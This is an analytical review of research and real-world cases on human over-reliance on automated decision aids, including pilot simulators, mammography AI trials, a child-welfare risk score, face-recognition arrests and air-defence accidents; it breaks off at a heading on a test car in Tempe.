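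The recalculation most affects the result for the lesson about bias. Skitka reports that students who received it made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. On her published figures, the gap of 1.25 errors between bias training and normal training is still significant, but the gap of 0.72 between bias training and the must-verify instruction is not. The must-verify group is the fairer comparison because both groups heard that they had to check every directive, and only the bias-training group also learned about the bias. The experiment therefore supports bias training as a whole, but it is weak evidence that explaining the bias adds much to a firm instruction to verify.

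Training may have reduced only commission errors because a wrong directive can still remind a trained student to check the gauge. The student gets no such reminder when the aid gives no directive.

Another experiment in Skitka's report fits this explanation. Seventy students imagined a flight in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other was failing. They knew how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. Overall, they showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. If people weigh the evidence sensibly once it is in front of them, the simulator students probably followed wrong directives mainly because they hadn't looked at it. However, imagining a flight is much easier than flying one, and Rosbach's pathologists gave up their own assessments even after looking.

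Omission errors may need practice instead of explanation, since practice with silent failures did reduce them in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

### What the crew experiment could not detect

The finding that a co-pilot made no difference rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Students followed about 54% of the wrong directives overall. If both members of a pair had checked independently and either could have stopped the action, pairs would have followed about 29%, or 1.8 of the six instead of 3.3. An experiment with 48 crews of each size would almost certainly have detected that difference, but it would probably have missed a reduction of half an error.

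The co-pilots also had little chance to help, because they had arithmetic to do and could not press the buttons themselves. A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red had to tell the pilot, who then had to act in time. The results include only the pilot's responses, so they don't show whether a silent co-pilot had noticed the problem. The experiment tested one rather weak form of shared monitoring and provides little evidence about a second person who judges the case separately.

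The training had an easier test because students flew the simulator straight after their instructions, and the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts. The bias lesson also described the exact errors the experimenters would count, which may have made students suspect that the aid would soon mislead them. Those students still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Skitka does not report how often each group rejected correct directives, so some of the improvement could have come from general distrust of the aid.

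The experiment varied both training and crew size, so it could in principle test whether training helps pairs more than individuals, but it had far too few crews to do so. With 16 crews in each combination of training and crew size, it could reliably detect a difference between pairs and individuals in the benefit of bias training only if that difference was at least about 2.6 errors. The overall benefit of bias training was only 1.25 errors.

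### Professional pilots

Student pairs have no experience of working as a crew, so it is important to test professional pilots as well. Mosier and colleagues did this in a NASA simulator, in a companion study published in 2001. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem in these crews too.

Skitka explains that the NASA simulation of pilots used only two-person crews. Comparing them with lone pilots therefore requires separate experiments, which may have differed in the pilots, the flights or the failures. The study shows that professional pairs still make these errors, but it did not measure how many more one of the pilots would have made alone. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites it as evidence that crews have no obvious advantage over individuals.

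Bias training helped students, but it may not help pilots, since the pilots in the engine-fire simulation already knew the right procedure and did not follow it.

### Pairs who share the checking

Skitka's experiment counted errors but did not measure how much each student checked, so it cannot show whether the co-pilots made the pilots less careful. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) measured checking directly and found that people who thought a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less than people working alone, and ran a higher risk of omission errors. This is social loafing, but as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out, it doesn't prove that a pair is worse than one person, because two people who each check less may still check more in total than one person working alone.

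Their own experiment compared the combined checking of pairs with the checking of individuals. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system repeatedly reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could verify each report by opening two readings. They also calculated chemical orders and changed the coolant. Some participants were solely responsible for monitoring the system. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring it too, and that only the team's result would count.

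| | Reports fully checked (of 144) | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Each member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| At least one member of the pair | 125.00 | 87% |

If two people had each kept checking at the solo rate, independently, they would together have checked about 137 reports. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the improvement that pairs could have made. The remaining advantage over one person was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

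That conclusion is too strong for such a small experiment. With only nine or so pairs, it could easily have missed a real gain of nine percentage points. The trend over time is more worrying. Pairs checked more than individuals in the first eight minutes, but people working alone gradually checked more and those with a partner slightly less, so most of the pairs' advantage disappeared over 48 minutes, much less than a working shift. The automation never failed, however, so the results concern checking and not errors.

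*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's.

A 25% reduction does not fully explain why the pairs had no advantage. If a person alone finds 80% of failures, each member of a pair would find 60%, and together they would find 84% if their misses were unrelated. On that assumption, a pair should do better than one person unless that person already finds nearly 90%. The partners may have missed the same failures, or the advantage may have been too small for the experiments to detect.

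Cymek also found that people who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. The pairs then did better than individuals. This result is more encouraging for accountability than Kupfer's experiment, in which a reminder of legal responsibility changed little. Kupfer's participants were already making the decision alone, whereas Cymek's could otherwise share responsibility with a partner. An organisation that already pays for two people can record what each of them catches at little extra cost.

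Adding more people without such records could reduce overall reliability. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each new person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### Second inspectors who cannot see the first answer

Loafing is less of a problem when two people inspect the same material in sequence and the second cannot see the first's decisions. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this arrangement with a task modelled on mammography. Sixty participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. A tenth of the images contained a target, and participants had to move a small window over each image to bring it into focus. Twenty people worked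 alone. The others believed that they were the first or second inspector in a team, that neither inspector would see the other's marks, and that only the team's result would count.

| | Targets found (of 9 per block) | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 | 40% |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 50% |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 46% |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.38 | 71% |

Neither inspector put in measurably less effort than people working alone. Based on their individual scores, the pairs would have found about 73% of the targets if the two inspectors' misses had been unrelated. They found 71%, so they gained nearly all the benefit that independence could offer.

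Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair over the whole session against 1.6 for a person alone. They found about 11 more targets with 1.4 more false alarms, which looks like an excellent trade-off. It would look worse in real breast screening, where there is much less to find because only three to five women in every 1,000 have cancer.

In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They searched the images for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets. Pairs still found more targets than individuals. Showing the first inspector's marks therefore weakens the second check but leaves it useful, and can save time and reduce false alarms.

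The risk of loafing is greater when the first checker is very reliable. Cymek describes a 2022 experiment with Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals after a partner who made almost no errors. Those who could see the partner's ratings checked much less and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. When people could not see the ratings, they did not loaf. In another laboratory's document-checking experiment, people also loafed after a highly reliable reviewer, but not after a less reliable one. Second checkers seem to learn to trust a reliable colleague much as users learn to trust a reliable decision aid.

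These inspection experiments involved no automated aid, so they leave out the influence that the same wrong output would have on both inspectors.

### A machine as the first inspector

A decision aid that marks problems before a person looks acts as a first inspector. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf with such a partner. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received images that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot found every defect in the first three blocks of images, then missed five of the 24 defects in the last block.

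People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (missing 15%), while people working after the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%). The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could not have improved detection, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

Students in both groups searched for about the same time, uncovered about the same area of each image, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw, much as some of the Berlin students had with their readings.

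This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on proof of checking. A log would have shown that these students inspected nearly the whole board. To find out whether people are paying attention, an organisation needs to test which errors they catch, for example by giving them some cases with known errors.

Skitka's first experiment also suggests that people can shift responsibility onto a machine. Students who said the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after the task, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew they had made.

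### Groups and second opinions with AI

Members of a group that discusses a case can each put forward a view and challenge the others, unlike crews that share the monitoring. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using AI advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer by one standard, accuracy equality, which requires decisions to be equally accurate for different sets of defendants. Groups were also more willing to give the AI credit when their decisions were correct.

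Equal accuracy for Black and white defendants does not show that groups rely on AI better than individuals do. A group that was right about 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants would meet this standard, while a person who was right about 70% and 65% would not, despite making fewer errors about both. People who share credit for correct decisions with the AI may also feel less responsible for its mistakes. But Chiang and colleagues measured credit, and people may treat blame differently.

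*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports experiments on another arrangement, in which one person makes the decision but sees a colleague's opinion as well as the AI's. The paper points out that people sometimes give others' advice too little weight and sometimes rely too much on poor advice, so the user can misjudge the colleague's opinion too.

The value of a second opinion depends on what the user does when the two advisers disagree. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a colleague is right in 70, and their errors are unrelated.

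| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague agrees with the AI | 56 | 6 |
| Colleague disagrees with the AI | 24 | 14 |

A user who rejects the AI's advice whenever the colleague disagrees will avoid 14 errors but make 24 new ones. A user who instead investigates those 38 cases could catch 14 of the AI's 20 errors without rechecking the other 62 cases. An independent second judgement is most useful here for choosing which cases to investigate, as in Agudo's proposal to send disagreements to an outside auditor. The benefit shrinks if the colleague has already seen the AI's answer, because the colleague will then disagree with fewer of the AI's errors.

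Salimzadeh and Gadiraju write in *When in Doubt!* that researchers have a limited understanding of how human peers and groups work with AI, even though groups make many real-world decisions.

### Testing training and a second person together

The crew experiment compared an established form of training with a second person in a weak role. Its figures allow a rough estimate of what a stronger second person might have added. The estimates below assume that two people judge each directive separately, that their errors are unrelated, and that either can stop a wrong action.

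| Wrong directives followed | One judgement (observed average) | Two independent judgements (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 64% | 41% |
| Automation bias training | 43% | 19% |

On these assumptions, a second judgement would have helped about as much as the bias training, and using both would have cut commission errors by more than two-thirds. Real pairs would do worse, because both people would find some of the same wrong directives convincing. Training could make their errors more alike if both learned to look for the same warning signs and missed the same others. The second person would also reject some correct directives, and the estimates don't include those errors.

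An experiment could test these assumptions by training some crews and not others, and by separately varying whether a second person judged each case independently. It would count how often people rejected good advice as well as how often they accepted bad advice, and test them again months later. Fasolo and colleagues found no such direct comparison in their review, which makes the crew study unusual despite its flaws.

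The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If results varied as much as Skitka's did, an experiment would need about 1,000 crews, compared with Skitka's 96, to have a good chance of detecting that a second person changed the benefit of training by half. Researchers could recruit enough laypeople online, but they would struggle to find that many airline crews or pairs of radiologists.

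## Evidence from tools in daily use

Tools in daily use can provide larger samples than experimenters can easily recruit. A screening programme may cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and its radiologists know that real patients depend on their decisions. But hospitals and public agencies rarely change one thing at a time, so their records usually show how the whole system performed, and over-reliance is only one of many things that could have affected the result.

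### Computer-aided detection in American breast screening

Breast screening is a good place to look for missed problems because cancer registries record tumours found after a radiologist has judged a mammogram clear. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether each needed follow-up. In 2001, American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

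Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
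| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, so differences in skill between users and non-users cannot explain it. If the software caused the difference, it raised the number of cancers these radiologists missed from about 10 to 17 in every 100.

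Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, because it comes from a subgroup in an observational study. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which at the usual cancer rate would include around 225 cancers. Many of the radiologists used CAD at one site and not at another, so their two sets of patients may have differed. They may also have used CAD more for difficult mammograms.

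Even if CAD did lower sensitivity, over-reliance may not be the reason. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities when CAD had not marked them, which suggests omission errors. But on the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses that many marks may also dismiss the true one, which would be under-reliance. The registries recorded which cancers the radiologists missed but not whether CAD had marked them, so it is unclear whether the problem was over-reliance or under-reliance, which call for opposite kinds of training.

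### A Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could show which mammograms needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading without AI or to a new workflow:

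1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading.
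4. The software singled out roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In both groups, a radiologist could send a difficult case to a meeting where two colleagues decided together. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

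| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the workflow if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The data ruled out a rise of more than 18%, so the workflow narrowly passed, but the data do not show that interval cancers fell.

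The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Chance may explain part of the mismatch, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Sensitivity counts such slow-growing cancers only if a radiologist finds them at screening. Finding 76 more of them would have raised it from 73.8% to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same. Early detection may still help these women, since the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

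### What the Swedish trial can say about over-reliance

MASAI tested the whole workflow. The two groups differed in the number of readers, the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them. The trial also does not show how often radiologists made errors because they followed the software. A workflow can cause some over-reliance and still find more cancers overall, just as Skitka's students scored higher with an aid that sometimes misled them.

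The designers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scored mammograms should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high-scored ones should make them look harder. Only the marks followed the judge-first principle, because the score was on the screen before the radiologist had formed an opinion.

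This is sensible as long as the score is right. But when the software gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, the score reassures the first radiologist and also means that no second radiologist reads the image. In standard double reading, the second radiologist still reads it even if the first misses the cancer. The trial's overall results suggest that gains elsewhere outweighed any such losses, but they could hide a type of cancer that the software scores too low. The radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it (31 against 40), although they found more of the other types. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention an earlier study that did not find unusually low scores for invasive lobular cancers. These cancers would still be the first place to look for omission errors.

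The best evidence that the radiologists did not defer blindly to the software comes from the extra-high-risk group. The software placed 655 mammograms in this group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women, or about 255, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. They kept the false-positive rate low by turning down the other 400 or so flags. The published figures don't show whether they turned down the right ones, because later cancers among those women had not yet been counted.

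Radiologists may also have come to trust the software more as the trial went on. After the first 80,000 women, the AI group's detection rate was about 20% higher than the other group's, compared with 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the system and gained confidence from seeing its flags confirmed. Growing trust could improve detection while making the software's rare errors more dangerous. But trust may not have grown. The overall figures imply a gain of well over 50% among the last quarter of women, but that estimate rests on fewer than 100 cancers in each group and does not differ significantly from the 20% gain among the first 80,000.

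A follow-up analysis could test for over-reliance more directly. The researchers could run the software on the standard group's mammograms, pick out the cancers it would have scored low, and calculate what share of them the radiologists had found without it. If radiologists in the AI group found a much smaller share of their own low-scored cancers, the cause would be either the reassuring score or the lack of a second reader. Separating the two would require a third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and both saw the score.

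The difference between MASAI's results and those of the American study does not show that the technology has improved, though it may have. The American radiologists used different software for a different purpose, mostly without a second reader, and were not randomly assigned to use it. Their sensitivity of 85% also cannot be compared with MASAI's 80%, because the American researchers counted cancers for only one year after a mammogram and American radiologists recalled about 9% of women, against 2% in Sweden.

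How the AI is used in the workflow also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues describe two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. In the Swedish study, the AI sent suspicious cases to a meeting and did not guide the first reading. Different software could also explain the smaller gain.

### Whether the skill to check survives

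Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists already had more than five years' experience of screening. Every safeguard that relies on a person to catch the aid's errors depends on skill like theirs, which regular use of the aid may weaken.

The evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomized trials of AI software that highlights possible growths during the examination. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

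A Polish study from 2025 covered four centres that had begun to use the same kind of AI software for some colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The researchers did not compare these centres with others that had never adopted AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have had heavier workloads. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the finding as a signal, its label for results from a single study or a design open to confounding. The fall also came within months, which seems fast for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for years. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something.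 That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

A rough calculation shows how much AI use would offset such a loss. If AI adds 14.4 percentage points to detection when it is on, as in the first trial, and regular use takes away 6.0 points when it is off, a clinic would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI for at least 30% of its colonoscopies. With the smaller gain from the second trial, the figure is about 40%. These numbers come from different hospitals and patients, but they suggest that the average loss matters little for a clinic with AI in every room.

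The greater concern is the adenomas that the AI fails to highlight. A doctor whose unaided search has become worse will probably miss more of those even with the software running, and the overall detection rate could still look excellent. The Polish figures do not measure this. A hospital could check by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking their results, which would also give the doctors practice. However, some patients would go without software that might have helped them, so recorded examinations would be a better choice where they are realistic enough.

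### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Experience gained before the aid was introduced may also explain one of the most encouraging results from a public agency. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", or send for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has used government records about the people involved to score each case from 1 to 20. It estimates the chance that a child will later be placed outside the home or that someone will call about the child again. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the case appears as a "mandatory screen-in", which the worker can still screen out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

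After the launch, the county discovered a fault that made some database queries return zero when the true value was higher. Many scores were only slightly wrong, but some cases lacked a mandatory label they should have had, and others had one in error. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made in cases up to December 2017. Their data, which included a period before the launch, covered 11,802 calls in which the workers had a real choice.

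| Type of case | Screened in |
|---|---|
| Before the tool: cases that would have earned a mandatory label | 58% |
| With the tool: cases that should have had the label | 71% |
| With the tool: cases that displayed the label | 66% |
| With the tool: cases that displayed the label in error | 57% |

The rise from 58% to 71% suggests the tool influenced the workers, but the lower rate for wrongly labelled cases suggests they did not follow it blindly. They did better still with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated cases that workers had screened in, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the extra investigations seem justified.

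These errors were probably unusually easy to catch, because a false zero can change a score only if the family has a history on record. Workers could still read that history in the county's data system, and they also had the call itself. They would have much less to work with if an aid were wrong because of something nobody had recorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The colonoscopy study raises the same worry.

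Cases that deserved the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the label made no difference to these cases, it is unclear why their screen-in rate rose by 13 points when the tool arrived. Perhaps the most badly underestimated cases had such extensive histories that workers would have screened them in anyway, or there were too few of them to reveal a moderate effect.

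Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they screened in overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. This may be because a worker who ignores a real danger may have to answer for a child's death, whereas an unnecessary visit burdens a family. Unnecessary investigations can also harm other children, because each one may take the place of another investigation. The county investigates as many cases as it has staff for, and the overall screen-in rate was about 45% both before and after the launch.

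### What the supervisor's approval did

Under Allegheny County's approval rule, a worker needs permission to reject the mandatory label but not to accept it, and can dismiss a low-scored case without permission. The rule protects against under-reliance on high scores but not against over-reliance, which it may increase by making disagreement more work.

Workers nevertheless screened out 34% of the cases with the label, and 43% of those labelled in error. A supervisor must have approved each of these decisions, so supervisors were clearly not enforcing the tool's advice automatically. The records do not show what else supervisors contributed. When a wrongly labelled case was investigated, the worker may have believed the score, had a good reason of their own to investigate, or wanted to screen the case out but been unwilling to ask. A supervisor may also have refused a request to screen it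 out. Only some of these explanations would count as over-reliance by the worker.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary the parts of the arrangement to see which ones mattered. The county could learn more by comparing families with placement scores of 17 and 18, on either side of the threshold. These families should be very similar, but only the second group needs approval to be screened out. A jump in the screen-in rate between the two groups would show the combined effect of the label and the approval rule. To separate the two effects, the county would have to show the label in some cases without requiring approval.

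A rule to reduce over-reliance might instead require approval to investigate a family when the worker's own notes contained little cause for concern, or have a supervisor review a sample of cases in which the worker and the tool agreed. Such a review might also have exposed the fault sooner. The workers corrected many individual scores, apparently without realising that the tool was malfunctioning. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, although they might also have trusted that display and stopped reading the original records.

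People who handle one case at a time cannot easily notice a general decline in an aid's performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly when outside researchers evaluated it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem, but an audit of pooled cases could have.

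### Why a low override rate proves little

Many agencies have no second set of scores to compare with the first, and record only how often staff change the aid's output. Poland's unemployment offices are a well-known example. From 2014, clerks there interviewed people using a questionnaire, and a computer system used the answers to place each person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

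That may well have been over-reliance, but very different kinds of behaviour can produce the same override rate. Each row of this table describes an imaginary office that handles 1,000 profiles and changes five.

| Wrong profiles | Wrong profiles corrected | Right profiles changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 5 | 0 | 195 |
| 200 | 0 | 5 | 205 |

The first office relies on its system exactly as it should. The second corrects almost none of the errors, and the third makes matters worse. To tell them apart, someone would have to judge a sample of cases without seeing the computer's profile. This would be difficult in Poland, because a profile was partly an administrative category, and no test could confirm it the way a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. It seems unlikely that a short questionnaire was right 99% of the time, but an auditor would need to find out how often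 it was wrong.

The count can also miss disagreement. A clerk who expected the system to produce an unhelpful profile could record an answer differently and then have no need to override the result. Clerks who did this relied on the system less than the official figures suggest.

Where clerks did defer to the Polish system, the remedy would depend on their reasons. Commentators have mentioned lack of time, fear of criticism from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Training could address only the last of these.

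High override rates are not reassuring by themselves either. Radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected about 61% of the extra-high-risk flags, which seems appropriate mainly because the trial also counted cancers and false alarms. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Their discretion helped widen a racial gap. An agency that set its staff a target for overrides could easily produce more such decisions.

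### Face recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police adopted several remedies together after a mistaken arrest that a low override rate would not have revealed. Face-recognition software had matched a blurred security image of a man stealing watches from a shop to Robert Williams's old driving-licence photograph. The police put that photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video, but had not witnessed the theft, picked him out. Officers arrested Williams in January 2020.

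The line-up was far from an independent second judgement. The software searches for people who resemble the person in the image, and a witness who then chooses the closest resemblance will tend to choose the same person, whether or not that person is guilty.

The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and accepted new rules. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They can put a person identified by face recognition in a line-up only if independent evidence links that person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

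The corroboration rule is the most promising part because it addresses the weakness that led to Williams's arrest. A resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead a second person comparing the same two photographs, but it does not affect evidence such as a phone record or a fingerprint. The rule also applies to officers who have forgotten the training or never believed it. It can still fail if officers accept weak corroboration, such as the suspect living nearby, and training could help them recognise when evidence is independent.

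The arrest figures cannot separate the effects of these measures, because they all took effect together across the whole department. If wrongful arrests stop, the rule may have blocked them, or trained officers may have run fewer searches on poor images. Officers may also have been more careful because they knew an auditor or a judge might examine the file.

Wrongful arrests that become public are also too rare to show quickly whether the rules work. Three people are publicly known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit after face-recognition matches in about the seven years before the settlement. At that rate, there would be about a 40% chance of no new case in any two years even if the rules had no effect. The audit could also uncover old mistakes, making the department's record look worse while its practice was improving.

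Records from earlier in the process would be more useful. The department could publish how many searches officers request, how many produce a lead, and how many leads officers drop for lack of other evidence. A rise in dropped leads would suggest that the corroboration rule was working, and a fall in searches on poor-quality images would suggest that the training was. Even with these records, a police force that introduced the training in some precincts several months before others would learn far more about its separate effect than Detroit can, because Detroit's change reached everyone.

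## What accident investigations show

Detroit learned more about what to change from the details of one mistaken arrest than it could have from its arrest figures. Accident investigators also study one failure at a time, reconstructing what the machine displayed, how each person responded, and which safeguards were missing or switched off.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, they pick out threats and a person decides whether to fire, which makes them decision aids. In automatic mode, they fire unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the technology is very similar but the services manage it differently.

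In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics said that Patriot training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War was another reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice fired on coalition aircraft that had been wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. In at least one of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the shot, and the operator made a commission error by confirming the attack. The Army also had rules of engagement and airspace orders intended to prevent such mistakes.

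The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found a series of human and machine failures and criticised the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Retraining the operators would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. But the approval step also depended on training. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

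The Navy favoured human control in its AEGIS system. Several trained sailors help identify each aircraft that AEGIS tracks, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In July 1988, the crew of the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes nevertheless mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending.

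| | Patriot, 2003 | AEGIS, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| System's information | Wrong | Right, according to Kahn and colleagues |
| What the operators did | Accepted it | Acted against it |
| Who had to judge | An operator confirming the system's choice | Several sailors identifying the aircraft |
| Deaths | 3 | Nearly 300 |

The Vincennes error was the opposite of the one in the Patriot shootings, but it may not strictly have been under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues describe a bias against the automation, yet they also say that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing. If the crew never took in the information, they cannot have rejected it because it came from a computer. They saw the attack they expected. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.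 The pilots in the 1998 simulator study made a similar mistake when they remembered warning signs that fitted their decision but had never appeared.

Having several people involved did not prevent the error. They shared the same stress and the same expectation, so their mistakes were probably far from independent.

The case for the Navy's sceptical training is also weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues' main example is a manual from 1991, three years after the shooting, so it does not show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft by radio may malfunction and advises sending other aircraft to look. But if there is no time for that and no correct reply comes, the manual states that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a sailor who followed it would still fire despite doubting the equipment.

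The comparison shows that either approach can fail, but not which is safer. The services differed in staffing, doctrine and training, so nobody can separate the effect of training from that of structure. The accidents, 15 years apart and in different wars, are also too few to compare rates. Patriot's automatic default also had a purpose, since a crew that takes too long to check a ballistic missile may be hit by it. Kahn and colleagues do not say what either service changed afterwards, so it is unclear whether any correction worked.

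### The test car in Tempe

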